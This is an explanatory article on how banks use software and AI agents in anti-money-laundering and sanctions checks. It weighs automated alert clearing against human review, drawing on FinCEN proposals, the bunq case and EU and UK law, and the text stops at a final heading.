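# AI in anti-money-laundering and sanctions checks: what is lost when human review is automated

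## How banks check customers and payments, and what human review adds

To help keep criminal money out of the financial system, banks must by law find out who their customers are, watch accounts for signs of crime, and refuse to deal with people, companies and governments under sanctions. Anti-money-laundering (AML) law covers the first two tasks, and bankers call the first "know your customer", or KYC. Under sanctions law, by contrast, a government publishes lists of names, and a bank that moves money for someone on a list can break the law without meaning to.

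Software has for years done much of the searching when banks check customers and payments, while people have decided what the results mean. AI systems can now make many of those decisions too, and people disagree about how many they should make. The example below follows one customer through the checks to show where people make decisions. It uses American rules, and thresholds and deadlines differ elsewhere.

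### Who owns the customer

A small firm that imports machine parts wants a bank account. Two holding companies, A and B, each own half of it. Allan owns 60% of A and Betty owns 40%. Betty, Carl and Diane each own a third of B. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces AML law, uses this ownership structure as a worked example in its *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026). CDD stands for customer due diligence.

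The bank must identify every person who owns 25% or more of the firm, directly or through other companies, and one person who runs it. To calculate a person's stake, the bank multiplies the shares along each chain of ownership and adds the results. For example, Allan holds 60% of 50%, or 30%. Betty holds 20% through company A and 16⅔% through company B, or 36⅔% in total. Carl and Diane hold 16⅔% each, which is below the threshold. The bank need not record their names unless one of them manages the firm or the bank chooses a lower threshold, as FinCEN allows. If it doesn't record them, a later search of the file against a sanctions list will not find them.

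For Allan and Betty, the bank collects a name, a date of birth, an address and a government identification number. Software can read the identity documents, compare them with other records and flag any mismatches. A level-1 analyst, who does a quick first review, resolves simple flags such as an old address, a misspelt surname or a blurred photocopy. A level-2 investigator takes the cases that remain unclear, such as a chain of owners that leads to an untraceable company. FinCEN requires the bank to have procedures for cases where it cannot form a reasonable belief that it knows who the owners are. The bank can then turn the firm away, and forged papers may also give it grounds to report the case to the authorities.

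When identifying a firm's owners, the bank may rely on what the firm's representative tells it and need not investigate the ownership structure itself, as long as it knows of no facts that would reasonably cast doubt on the answers. This condition matters because somebody has to notice such facts. Since February 2026, a bank no longer has to identify the owners again each time the firm opens a new account. It must do so only when it learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information or when its own risk procedures require it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm's client alert, welcomes FinCEN's proposal of 17 November to make this change permanent, on the ground that asking the same customer the same questions again yields little. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that a final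 rule of August 2026 also permanently exempts US companies from reporting their owners to FinCEN.

### What the customer does with the account

Once an account is open, software monitors its transactions. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, published by FFIEC, the joint council of US bank regulators, describes these monitoring systems. The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US AML law. Some systems apply fixed rules, such as looking for cash deposits of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 within 15 days. This rule targets launderers who split their deposits to avoid the reports banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. Other systems, which FFIEC calls "intelligent", compare an account's activity with its own history or with the activity of similar customers.

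Suppose the importer deposits $9,000 in cash four times in two weeks. The software raises an alert, and the level-1 analyst checks the file for an ordinary explanation, such as the firm having just sold its old forklifts for cash. If the file supports one, the analyst clears the alert, closing it as harmless. If nothing explains the money, the case goes to a level-2 investigator, who reads through the account history, searches outside sources and may have someone ask the customer where the cash came from. According to Morrison Foerster, US regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks may ask such questions, provided they do not reveal that a report to the authorities exists.

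A bank must file a suspicious activity report, or SAR, on transactions of $5,000 or more when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect money laundering, an attempt to evade the reporting rules, or activity with no apparent lawful purpose. Deposits near $10,000 are not enough by themselves, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025); the bank also needs some reason to think the customer is evading the rules. The bank has 30 days to file, or up to 60 if it cannot name a suspect. That period starts when a review gives grounds for suspicion, which may be some time after the software raised the alert.

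The investigator usually only recommends whether to file a SAR, and an authorized person or committee then decides. FFIEC calls this decision "an inherently subjective judgment". It therefore tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process for deciding, and not to challenge most individual decisions. A SAR does not freeze anything, and the importer may keep its account and never learn that the report exists.

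### Whom the customer pays

Next the importer sends money to a supplier in Türkiye. Before the payment leaves, software compares the names in it with sanctions lists. The *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019), published by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes screening as comparing one string of text with another, and stresses that an alert is not in itself a sign of sanctions risk. Banks screen customers when they take them on and periodically afterwards, and commonly screen cross-border payments while there is still time to stop them.

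Exact comparison would miss too many matches, so the software uses fuzzy matching, which also catches names that are spelled similarly or sound alike. A supplier called Abdurrahman can then trigger an alert for a listed Abd al-Rahman. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) built synthetic customers from the UK and EU sanctions lists and found that fuzzy matching caught only 69% of listed people whose Arabic-origin names appeared in Turkish spelling. The other 31% never raised an alert on their own list entry, which careful review of alerts cannot correct.

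When an alert appears, the level-1 analyst mainly checks whether the supplier's date of birth conflicts with every date on the list entry, and whether the name is a different one or the same one spelled differently. OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, recommends comparing the full entry with all the information the bank has, and asking the parties for documents if something is missing. If the bank can reasonably determine that the match is false, the payment may go ahead.

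Suppose the supplier's passport gives a birth date of 3 December 1971 and the list gives 12 March 1971. Written as 03/12 and 12/03, the dates differ only in the order of day and month. Under the bank policy that Huyut used, this is a minor discrepancy and does not clear the supplier. The case goes to level 2, where the investigator compares place of birth, passport number and known addresses. If several details agree, nothing rules out the match, and no licence or exemption covers the payment, the bank has to act.

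The bank's response depends on who has an interest in the money. If the supplier is on OFAC's main list of blocked persons, the bank must freeze the funds in a separate interest-bearing account. If the payment would violate sanctions but involves no blocked person, as with some trade with a sanctioned region, the bank must reject it. Either way, it has 10 business days to report to OFAC. Neither step requires anyone to suspect the supplier of a crime. Reviewers decide whether to freeze funds based on identity and whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) based on suspicion, so the two kinds of alert call for rather different judgment.

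### One true match in a thousand

Nearly all of these sanctions alerts are false positives, mostly because listed people are rare. Imagine a bank that screens 10 million names and payments a year, of which 100 involve someone on a list. If its filter catches all 100 and wrongly flags just under 1% of the rest, the bank gets 100,000 alerts a year, of which 99,900 are false.

The example bank's filter correctly clears 99% of innocent names, but there are so many of them that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the true matches. Cutting the error rate tenfold would still leave about 10,000 false alarms alongside the same 100 true matches.

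Banks can reduce false positives by narrowing the search. The Wolfsberg Group sees little point in screening against "weak aliases", meaning nicknames and other general labels such as "Ahmed the Tall". Latvijas Banka (2024), Latvia's central bank, gives the example of an institution that dropped weak aliases after a risk assessment because they produced so many false positives. Narrowing the search this way carries some chance of a miss, meaning a true match that never raises an alert or that someone clears by mistake.

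Davies' *Secondary Sanctions Screening* (2026), a consultancy's white paper, estimates that 90–95% of sanctions alerts are false positives and that each takes an analyst 5 to 20 minutes. The example bank's false-positive rate of 99.9% is well above that range, so it is a hard case. At Davies' handling times, its 100,000 alerts would take 8,300 to 33,000 hours a year, or roughly 5 to 20 full-time analysts, and each analyst would see about 5 to 20 true matches a year. Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure here, because an analyst who cleared every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time and would let through every sanctioned party.

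### What a reviewer supplies besides the decision

The output of level-1 review is a long series of yes-or-no answers, almost all of them "no". The reviewers can also contribute in other ways, some of which nobody planned.

One thing human review adds is delay. While a payment is held for review, a second document may arrive or the customer may change their story. Banks already choose to give up some of this delay by keeping lists of parties that have set off false alarms before, which the Wolfsberg Group calls "Good Guys" lists and OFAC calls false hit lists. The software suppresses later alerts about these parties, so payments that would have triggered an alert go through without review, even if the party's circumstances have changed.

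People also notice facts that the rules don't cover. For example, the importer's representative might phone someone else before answering each question about the business. The form has no field for this, but behaviour like it would end the bank's right to accept the ownership answers without checking them. FFIEC lists employees' own observations, alongside software, among the normal sources of suspicion. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, counts staff reports as a sanctions control in their own right, especially those from managers who deal with customers.

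An analyst who thinks the explanation for a payment is false can refuse to clear the alert, even if a sales manager wants it cleared. Some banks strengthen this safeguard with four-eyes review, in which a second person must approve the first person's decision to clear an alert, so either of them can block it.

Human review also makes specific people accountable. US rules require each bank to designate one or more people who answer for daily AML compliance, and FFIEC expects someone with real authority to make the final decision on a SAR. A supervisor can question that person. The prospect of being questioned may improve decisions, though it can also push people towards filing reports mainly to protect themselves.

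Reviewers also leave written reasons, though the law does not always require them. For sanctions, OFAC tells organisations to keep complete records of how they investigated a possible match, including what they relied on when they decided it was false. For suspicious activity, the FFIEC manual says banks should document a decision not to file a SAR, but the 2025 answers from FinCEN and the bank regulators, which the manual itself treats as more current, say this is not required. If a bank chooses to document the decision, a short note is usually enough. Under FFIEC's examination procedures, examiners test a bank by following a single alert through the whole process, which is harder when the notes are thin.

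Finally, a reviewer can be a witness when the wrongdoer is the bank or someone senior in it. Banks must report crimes that involve insider abuse whatever the amount, and when the suspect is the president or a director, staff should keep the SAR from that person, according to the guidance. Federal law shields employees as well as banks from civil liability for reporting possible crimes to the authorities. These rules depend on an employee having seen something. If ten analysts handle the importer's alerts over a few years and a manager tells each of them to look away, all ten could later say so.

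Human review can supply these things, but an analyst with only five minutes for a case and a queue of others waiting may add little more than a short delay and a stock phrase in the notes field.

### Four degrees of automation

How much of this survives depends on what the software does, and "AI in compliance" covers at least four arrangements.

In the oldest arrangement, rules raise alerts and people do everything after that. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) assumes this division of labour: software will flag innocent transactions, and "this is where human intervention becomes critical".

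In the second, a model ranks the alerts so that analysts start with the ones most likely to matter. Officially, people still close every case. But a system can easily go from ranking alerts to clearing them. Davies describes "secondary screening", in which another program analyses alerts before the final ones reach the case system. If that program drops an alert, no analyst sees it, so the software has cleared it, whatever the vendor calls the product.

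In the third arrangement, called human-in-the-loop control, the AI also recommends a decision. It compares the records, proposes "clear" or "escalate" and drafts the reason, and a person approves the proposal before it takes effect.

In the fourth, an AI agent clears alerts itself. People may watch the results, sample closed cases and step in, but they do not approve each closure. This is called human-on-the-loop control. Vendors are extending this approach to onboarding. Patil, Bid and Basu of IBM (2026) write in *Reasoning agents enter the onboarding process for banks* that "orchestrator" agents, which coordinate the work, will replace the present sequence of separate checks.

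With the supplier's alert, an agent of this fourth kind would work roughly as follows:

1. It opens the alert and establishes which list, and which entry on it, the name has matched.
2. It fetches the payment details, whatever the bank holds on the supplier, and the full list entry with its aliases and dates of birth.
3. It classes the name as the same, a variant or different. Abdurrahman is a variant of Abd al-Rahman.
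4. It classes the date of birth as a match, a minor discrepancy or a conflict. The swapped day and month make this one a minor discrepancy.
5. If something it needs is missing, it looks for it in other records or requests a document.
6. It applies the bank's written policy and decides whether to clear the alert or escalate it. Here it should escalate, since neither the name nor the date rules the supplier out.
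7. It writes down its reason and carries out the decision, which means either releasing the payment or passing the case to level 2.

Huyut tested the middle of this sequence. The models received the policy, the customer record and the list entry together, and returned the two assessments, a decision and a reason. They did not fetch records or release payments. Huyut treated any reply the software could not read as an escalation, so a garbled answer took some of an investigator's time but could not let a listed person through. A bank that also lets an agent fetch records and release payments has to make escalation the default for every other way the agent can fail, including when a record does not load or a document never arrives.

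## The case for letting AI clear the checks

At the example bank, analysts clear about a thousand sanctions alerts for every listed party they find. Supporters of automation think this is a poor use of analysts' time. The work is much the same each time, and nearly everyone it delays is innocent. They argue that if an AI agent can do the work as well as an analyst, the bank should let it clear the obvious cases and put its investigators on the rest.

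Republican congressmen French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, and Warren Davidson made a version of this argument in a letter to FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, on 9 June 2026 (quoted in Ripon Advance, *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI*, 2026). They complained that compliance has "grown untethered from AML/CFT outcomes" (CFT means countering the financing of terrorism) and costs the industry an estimated $59 billion a year. That estimate covers far more than alert review, so it gives little idea of what a bank would save by automating alerts.

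Hill and Davidson blame the way supervisors punish mistakes. A bank may be fined for failing to file a necessary SAR but loses only some staff time by filing an unnecessary one, so it files when in doubt. They write that this produces "tens of millions of low-value filings" and diverts money from finding criminals to limiting the bank's liability. They want FinCEN to raise the thresholds for reports and make clear which SARs it doesn't need. Both changes would reduce the work even at a bank that doesn't use AI.

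They think AI "promises to revolutionize" how banks identify risk, and they accuse regulators of holding it back by "requiring parallel processes that undermine its commercial rationale". A bank that buys an AI system and keeps its analysts on the same alerts does pay twice. But running them side by side is the most direct way to learn which suspicious cases the AI clears that the analysts would not have cleared. It seems reasonable to debate how long a parallel run should last, but much less reasonable to skip it.

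### Queues, consistency and reading the whole file

Supporters also argue that AI could prevent backlogs. The example bank's 100,000 alerts a year come to 400 per working day. If its analysts can close only 390, the queue grows by ten a day and reaches 2,500 by the end of the year. At one true match per thousand alerts, two or three of those waiting involve a listed party, and the bank doesn't know which. Software with enough computing power could examine all 400 on the day they arrive.

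A queue of suspicious-activity alerts may do more harm. The 30-day deadline for filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) does not run while an alert waits for review, so a launderer may be able to keep moving money for weeks.

Analysts also judge similar files differently. One might accept the importer's explanation about the forklifts, while another asks for the receipt. An AI agent following one written policy should be more consistent, though it will tend to repeat any mistake in the policy or the model across all similar files.

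An analyst with ten minutes looks at the payment that raised the alert and perhaps a few earlier ones. An agent can read the customer's whole history every time, compare it with what the customer first told the bank, and write a full explanation for even the most routine alert. This would be better than a stock phrase in the notes field, provided that the agent reads the records correctly and its explanation matches the evidence, which only tests can establish.

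### The rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026

FinCEN (2026) has proposed rewriting its rules for AML programs in a direction that Hill and Davidson welcome. A bank's program consists of its compliance policies and controls, independent testing, staff training, and an officer in the United States who is responsible for the program. In 2025 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, criticised supervisors for a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation", and FinCEN presents the proposal as a move away from that focus.

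Under the proposal, a program is "effective" if the bank both establishes and maintains it. Morrison Foerster explains that establishing a program means designing it, and maintaining it means carrying out the design. The bank must update the design as its risks change and carry it out "in all material respects".

When a bank faces serious consequences depends on whether the fault lies in its program's design or in how the bank carried it out. If the design is inadequate, supervisors can act as they do now. If the design is sound but poorly carried out, they could bring an enforcement action or a major supervisory action under the program rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure, not for isolated or technical faults. Bank regulators would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice and consider its views before taking a major supervisory action under powers it has delegated to them.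 Criminal enforcement would continue as before, according to Morrison Foerster.

An AI agent could fail on either side of this line. Suppose a bank's own testing shows that small importers are high-risk, but the bank doesn't change the agent's instructions and the agent keeps clearing their cash deposits as low-risk. The bank would have no protection, because FinCEN gives nearly this example, without the agent, of a program that is not reasonably designed. If the instructions are sound and the agent wrongly clears one alert because a record failed to load, that is an isolated fault in carrying out the design. But if the same records fail to load every night and managers ignore the warnings for months, the fault could well be systemic. FinCEN's examples of serious failures include monitoring systems that miss material volumes or types of transactions, and it mentions growing backlogs as one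 way a bank might discover a problem.

The higher threshold makes it less risky to try an AI agent, since any agent will make some mistakes and one mistake would no longer put a bank at risk of a major penalty. But the threshold may still protect banks that use human reviewers more. Ten analysts tend to make scattered errors, while a single agent that misreads a certain kind of record misreads it for every customer who has one. The same number of wrong decisions could look isolated at a bank that uses analysts and systemic at one that uses an agent.

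The protection would not cover sanctions, because the proposal would amend FinCEN's AML program rules and OFAC administers sanctions separately. A bank whose agent released a payment to a supplier on a sanctions list could not defend itself by arguing that the error was isolated.

None of this is in force yet. Three bank regulators published matching proposals in April, the Federal Reserve followed on 7 July, and on 26 October Morrison Foerster still described all the agencies' versions as proposed rules. FinCEN wants to give institutions 12 months to prepare after it issues a final rule, so even a rule issued in December 2026 would not take effect until the end of 2027.

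### Adoption and results

FinCEN encourages banks to consider machine learning and generative AI, but it requires no particular technology and accepts that new tools may not suit smaller institutions. It also promises that a bank which experiments responsibly will run no extra risk of a major action "solely" because it used these tools. That promise covers only the choice of tool, so a bank would still be accountable if its tool failed badly.

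FinCEN would have to weigh a list of factors before taking a major action against a bank. One factor, quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss, is whether the bank is carrying out innovative activities "producing demonstrable outputs evincing the effectiveness" of its program, including "effective use" of AI. Paul Weiss takes this to mean that effective use of AI could count in a bank's favour when FinCEN decides whether to act.

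Under FinCEN's wording, a bank would get credit for demonstrated effectiveness, but not for merely buying an AI system. If using AI were enough to earn leniency, banks would have a reason to buy it whether or not it caught more crime, and a bank in trouble could point to its new system as evidence of good faith. FinCEN also warns against "paper programs" that meet the rule's technical requirements but do little to detect crime.

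The reply is partly convincing, but much depends on what FinCEN accepts as a demonstration. The proposal defines an effective program as one the bank has properly designed and carried out. It doesn't set a share of criminal payments that the bank must catch, and FinCEN says no institution can detect them all. "Outputs" could mean useful reports to the police, or it could mean alerts closed per hour, which would rise if the agent cleared every alert.

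The most important figure is how many true cases the agent clears, and banks would find it hard to demonstrate. Suppose the example bank's agent clears 99,000 alerts, including 10 of the 100 true matches. If investigators re-examine 1,000 of the cleared alerts at random, they have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding any of the 10 misses, so finding none would prove very little. The bank would learn more by running the agent on old cases that investigators have confirmed as true, though these leave out whatever the investigators missed.

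Because true cases are rare, human review looks wasteful, but it is also expensive to prove that an automated replacement works. FinCEN's proposal would give banks more room to try AI, but it leaves banks and examiners to work out most of that proof.

### bunq wins in court

The best-known legal fight over these methods took place in the Netherlands. The law firm Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring* describes how bunq, an Amsterdam online bank, uses AI to check customers and monitor transactions. DNB, the Dutch central bank and bunq's supervisor, investigated the bank in November 2018 and in July 2019 ordered it to change several practices.

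The main dispute was about how a bank should find out why a new customer wants an account. The bank needs to know because it can recognise unusual payments only if it has some idea of the usual ones. DNB wanted bunq to ask every new customer directly, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable. bunq preferred to infer the answer from data.

On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, accepted bunq's method. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* discusses the ruling. The law requires a bank to establish the purpose of a customer relationship, but the bank has some freedom in how it does so.

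Both sides published statements that day. In its message to customers, bunq (2022) called the case historic and wrote that the court had "ruled firmly in favor of our technology-driven philosophy". DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) began with the breaches. The tribunal had agreed that bunq failed to investigate where some customers' money came from, failed to establish who ultimately owned some corporate customers, and broke the rules on extra checks for politicians and other prominent people. DNB conceded that the tribunal had found DNB's evidence insufficient for several other alleged breaches.

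The judges accepted bunq's method but ruled against the bank on several questions about whether it had done the required work. The ruling helps supporters of automation on a point of law, because a supervisor who thinks a data-driven check is inadequate has to show why. The judges did not compare how many criminals each method catches. The method they accepted was also for getting to know new customers, which is a different task from letting an AI agent clear alerts.

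### DNB fines bunq

DNB had meanwhile kept checking on the bank. In June 2021 it told bunq that it had only partly fixed the problems, and that December it gave bunq a last chance to fix the rest. In 2022 it demanded the complete files of 26 high-risk customers, adding ten more in September. DNB's later decision, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), fined bunq €2.6 million for inadequate monitoring between January 2021 and May 2022.

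The fine doesn't reverse the ruling. It concerns the duty to keep monitoring customers after accepting them and, where necessary, to investigate the source of their money, an issue on which the tribunal had sided with DNB. The period the fine covers also ended before the ruling, so winning the case cannot have made bunq careless.

DNB based the fine on four customer files, one of which shows how a review can go wrong. The customer traded in flowers and plants. When it joined, bunq expected €20,000 to €40,000 a month to pass through the account. Within a few months, the volume was so high and the software raised so many alerts that bunq asked for an explanation. The trader sent a letter and supporting papers, and now expected about €1.5 million a month.

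The trader said it bought from the Netherlands, Ecuador, Kenya, Israel and Colombia. Nearly all the main suppliers named in its letter were Dutch, and DNB found no transactions with suppliers or buyers in the other four countries. It found large sums coming in from Russia and Belarus, large sums going out to Czechia and Lithuania, and many payments to and from companies the trader had never mentioned. Several transfers were for big round amounts, which DNB treats as a possible sign of laundering.

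A bunq analyst read the letter and concluded that the papers "show full transparency from the user". The analyst suggested clearing the account, and a second person agreed.

Across the four files, DNB found that bunq had closed most alerts without giving reasons or with reasons nobody could follow. When its analysts looked more closely, they usually examined the single transaction rather than the customer as a whole, and they often relied on mistaken assumptions. DNB thought bunq's choice of which transactions to report to the authorities was too arbitrary. bunq had acknowledged in 2023 that it might have accidentally missed some warning signs. It objected to the fine three days after DNB imposed it, and DNB ruled on the objection in October 2025 in its *Beslissing op bezwaar*.

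Supporters of AI review could cite the case of the flower trader. The software had raised the alerts and the contradictions were in the bank's own records, but two people approved the explanation anyway. An agent instructed to compare every named supplier with every payment might well have caught the mismatch. Opponents can reply that bunq's monitoring software also missed some transactions that DNB thought it should obviously have flagged, and an agent that only reviews alerts would never have seen those.

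DNB looked for customers who were both high-risk and unusual, then described four whose files it considered seriously deficient. bunq complained that the selection was careless, which DNB denied. Searching this way was sensible for finding bad files, but the case doesn't show how often bunq's analysts made mistakes, or whether an AI agent would have made fewer.

DNB used machine learning in that search too. To choose among bunq's private customers, it built a profile of each from pseudonymised data and ran an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits the data at random and marks as unusual any customer separated from the rest after only a few splits. Supervisors then used their own knowledge to pick files from the results. Business customers were too varied for the model to compare, so DNB's staff went through their data by hand, looking at factors such as turnover, payments involving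 high-risk countries and the number of alerts. This manual search led them to open the flower trader's file.

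## The case for a human decision in every check

Some people in compliance are happy for software to fetch records and even recommend a decision, but they want a person to decide. Supporters of automation mostly compare analysts and AI agents by error rate, and these critics object that a check does more than produce right answers. An article in A-Team Insight, a trade publication, describes the goal as better-informed human decisions rather than automated ones. In its strictest form, this view calls for human-in-the-loop control of every check, including the most routine alerts.

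### Doubting the question

Suppose the sale of some old forklifts explains the importer's cash deposits. An analyst who once worked in haulage might still wonder why a firm with no warehouse owned forklifts. The analyst can raise that question even though the bank's procedure doesn't cover it.

Practitioners often describe this ability as instinct. According to A-Team Insight, many financial-crime teams employ former police officers, who can tell when "something simply does not feel right". Money laundering reporting officers decide which suspicions a bank passes to the authorities. In KYC360's *The impact of the EU AI Act on Financial Services and AML*, Andrew Henderson, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, says these officers may have intuition that a machine lacks.

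Neither includes a measurement. An agent that reads the whole file could also list anything odd in it, and might well notice the forklifts. Its disadvantage is clearer with things that never reach the file, such as the representative who phones someone before answering each question. People can doubt whether a check asks the right question, but the two bunq reviewers who approved the flower trader's explanation didn't, and it is unclear how often others do.

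### Refusing an instruction

Now suppose the importer is a valuable client and a sales manager wants the alerts to stop. If ten analysts share the queue, the manager has to persuade every analyst who might get the case. Any of them can refuse, keep the manager's email and report it to the compliance officer. If an AI agent clears the alerts, the manager needs only one change to its instructions, such as a line that classes cash deposits by machinery dealers as low-risk. The agent would then clear every later alert of that kind without an analyst seeing it.

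The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, 2024/1624, gives some support to people who refuse. It requires banks to ensure that compliance officers and other staff who handle suspicions don't face retaliation. This protection doesn't extend to AI agents, which a bank can replace with ones that clear more alerts.

A bank could guard against this by requiring two people to approve every change to the agent's instructions and keeping a log that nobody can edit. That might expose pressure better than the present system does, since private pressure on an analyst leaves no log. But the safeguard would depend on the few people who approve changes and on someone reading the log. A refusal does not always work either, since managers at some banks have ignored staff who raised concerns.

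### Making the same mistake every time

An agent may let through more money than a team of analysts even if both miss the same share of true matches. Suppose 100 listed parties each try to send five payments through the example bank. Every payment raises an alert, and the bank permanently blocks a party the first time a reviewer catches it.

If analysts miss 10% of true matches at random, about ten parties get their first payment through, one of those gets a second through, and hardly any get a third, for a total of about 11 payments. Suppose an agent also misses 10%, but always the same ten parties, perhaps because it misreads one way of spelling their names. Each of the ten gets all five payments through, for a total of 50, and the bank hasn't caught any of them.

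A criminal can also exploit a consistent mistake by making small payments until one goes through, then using the same method again. Other banks may make the same mistake. UK Finance, the British banking trade association, says many institutions use the same vendors' platforms in several countries, though they configure them differently.

This calculation overstates the analysts' reliability because it assumes that their mistakes are independent. In practice they share the same training and written policy, and a second reviewer often reads the first one's notes before deciding. A consistent mistake is also easier to repair, because a bank that finds it can correct the AI agent and rerun all the old alerts. The argument supports having reviewers who make different mistakes. People can provide that, and a second model built differently might too, if tests showed that the two models didn't miss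 the same cases.

### Someone who answers for the decision

UK law gives analysts a personal reason to read the file. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank employee who suspects money laundering in the course of their work and doesn't report it can go to prison for up to five years. The offence also covers employees who had reasonable grounds for suspicion but didn't recognise them. If an AI agent clears the importer's alert, there may be no employee who saw the file and could have suspected anything.

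Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank also gives each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities, and one manager must answer for the bank's defences against financial crime. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can fine or ban the manager, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

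The regime has no separate role covering AI. Responsibility for an agent that clears alerts could therefore fall to the money laundering reporting officer, whose team used to clear them, or to the chief operations officer, who usually answers for technology. The bank should specify which manager is responsible in the written statements before it deploys the agent, or each may later say the other was responsible.

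If tests show that the agent clears listed people whose names appear in Turkish spelling, a manager who sends all such names to analysts has probably acted reasonably, while one who launches the agent unchanged probably has not. Either way, the manager is accountable for how the bank chose, tested and monitored the agent, but nobody expects them to have read every alert.

So the UK rule requires a manager who can explain what went wrong, but not a human decision in every check. Explaining is easier if an analyst can say what they were thinking. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* gives an example of what a manager might get from a machine-learning model instead. The model gives a customer a score of 0.97 and attributes 80% of it to cash received over three months, 15% to round amounts and 3% to cash paid out. That shows what raised the score, but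 not why anyone should find the customer suspicious. An agent built on a language model could give its reasons in words, which would help if tests show that those reasons can be trusted.

### What Article 76(5) requires

EU law will soon require human involvement in some decisions. The European Union's regulation applies from 10 July 2027, and Article 76(5) lets banks make decisions through automated processes, including AI, on three conditions:

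1. The software may use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's rules on customer due diligence.
2. For certain decisions, there must be "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate.
3. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a report of suspicion to the authorities.

The table applies the second condition to decisions a bank might make about the importer and other customers.

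| Decision | Does the second condition name it? |
|---|---|
| Open or refuse an account | Yes |
| Keep or close an account | Yes |
| Carry out or refuse a one-off transaction for someone with no continuing relationship with the bank | Yes |
| Apply more or less due diligence to a customer | Yes |
| Release or block an account holder's payment | No |
| Clear an alert | No |
| Report a suspicion | No, but the compliance officer must send the report |

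The condition applies to acceptances as well as refusals. An onboarding agent like the kind IBM describes could collect the importer's documents and trace its owners, but a person would have to be involved in accepting the firm as a customer.

The regulation doesn't define "meaningful". Where it allows banks to share AI-generated information, it requires "adequate human oversight", and the different wording suggests that Article 76(5) requires more. The Dutch Banking Association also thinks the article goes beyond general oversight. The association includes blocking any transaction among the decisions that need a person, whereas the regulation limits this to one-off transactions. Tozsa (2025), in slides published by the University of Luxembourg, notes that the regulation confirms AI-based compliance is lawful but comes with limited guidance.

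The right to an explanation may also be narrower than it sounds. Banks worry that explaining their models in detail would help criminals avoid detection. According to the Dutch Banking Association, a court confirmed in a case involving bunq that a bank's AML duties can outweigh a customer's request for such detail.

### Is clearing an alert one of these decisions?

A lawyer could argue that a person would have to take part every time the bank clears an alert. When an agent clears the importer's alert, the bank keeps the account open, which looks like a decision to maintain the relationship. The agent also ends an inquiry that might have gone further, which looks like a decision to apply less due diligence.

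The opposite reading seems stronger because most of the decisions on the list change the customer's position, and clearing an alert does not. The regulation also covers alert review elsewhere. Article 69 requires banks to "assess" transactions for suspicion, and Article 77 requires them to record each assessment and its result, even if they report nothing.

Article 73 also suggests that clearing an alert is not a decision under Article 76(5). It forbids a bank to tell customers that it has assessed their transactions for suspicion. Article 76(5) makes an exception only for reports, so if clearing an alert were a decision, the importer could ask for an explanation that Article 73 forbids the bank to give. It seems unlikely that the drafters intended this.

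The agent's next step may matter more. If it clears three alerts and then lowers the importer's risk rating, so that the bank monitors the account less closely, it has reduced due diligence, and the second condition would apply. The same may be true if it adds the supplier to a list of parties whose alerts the software suppresses. A bank that lets an agent clear alerts would be wise to leave risk ratings and suppression lists to people.

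The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, may settle some of this with its guidelines on how banks should monitor customers, which it opened for comment in *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026). According to *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the draft lets banks close alerts automatically only where automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious or unusual activity or other material risk. AMLA therefore doesn't seem to think every cleared alert needs a human decision. But the test is partly circular, because an alert also qualifies for automatic closure when the analysis misses a warning sign.

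Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, complained that the draft guidelines never say that human intervention must be meaningful. Comments closed on 3 September, and CMS expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Even a strict reading of Article 76(5) would mainly help customers, because it lets them challenge a bank that wrongly turns them away. When a bank wrongly clears a launderer, the people harmed are the victims of the underlying crime, who will probably never hear of the alert and have nothing to challenge.

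### Data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly agrees to, or that another law authorises with suitable safeguards. Article 76(5) appears to fall under the last exception.

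The GDPR protects people, not companies, so Allan and Betty could rely on it but their firm could not. It would rarely apply to a cleared alert, which usually has no effect on the customer, but it could well apply if an agent closed Betty's personal account.

A bank can't necessarily avoid the rule by adding a person at the end. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that calculates scores for lenders, argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if an agent rates Betty as high-risk and an analyst closes her account mainly because of the rating, the rating may count as the decision.

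The UK has loosened its own version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may automate most significant decisions if they tell the person and let them contest the result and get a human to intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, remain more restricted. A decision still counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a token approval would not change its legal status.

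### A signature every 72 seconds

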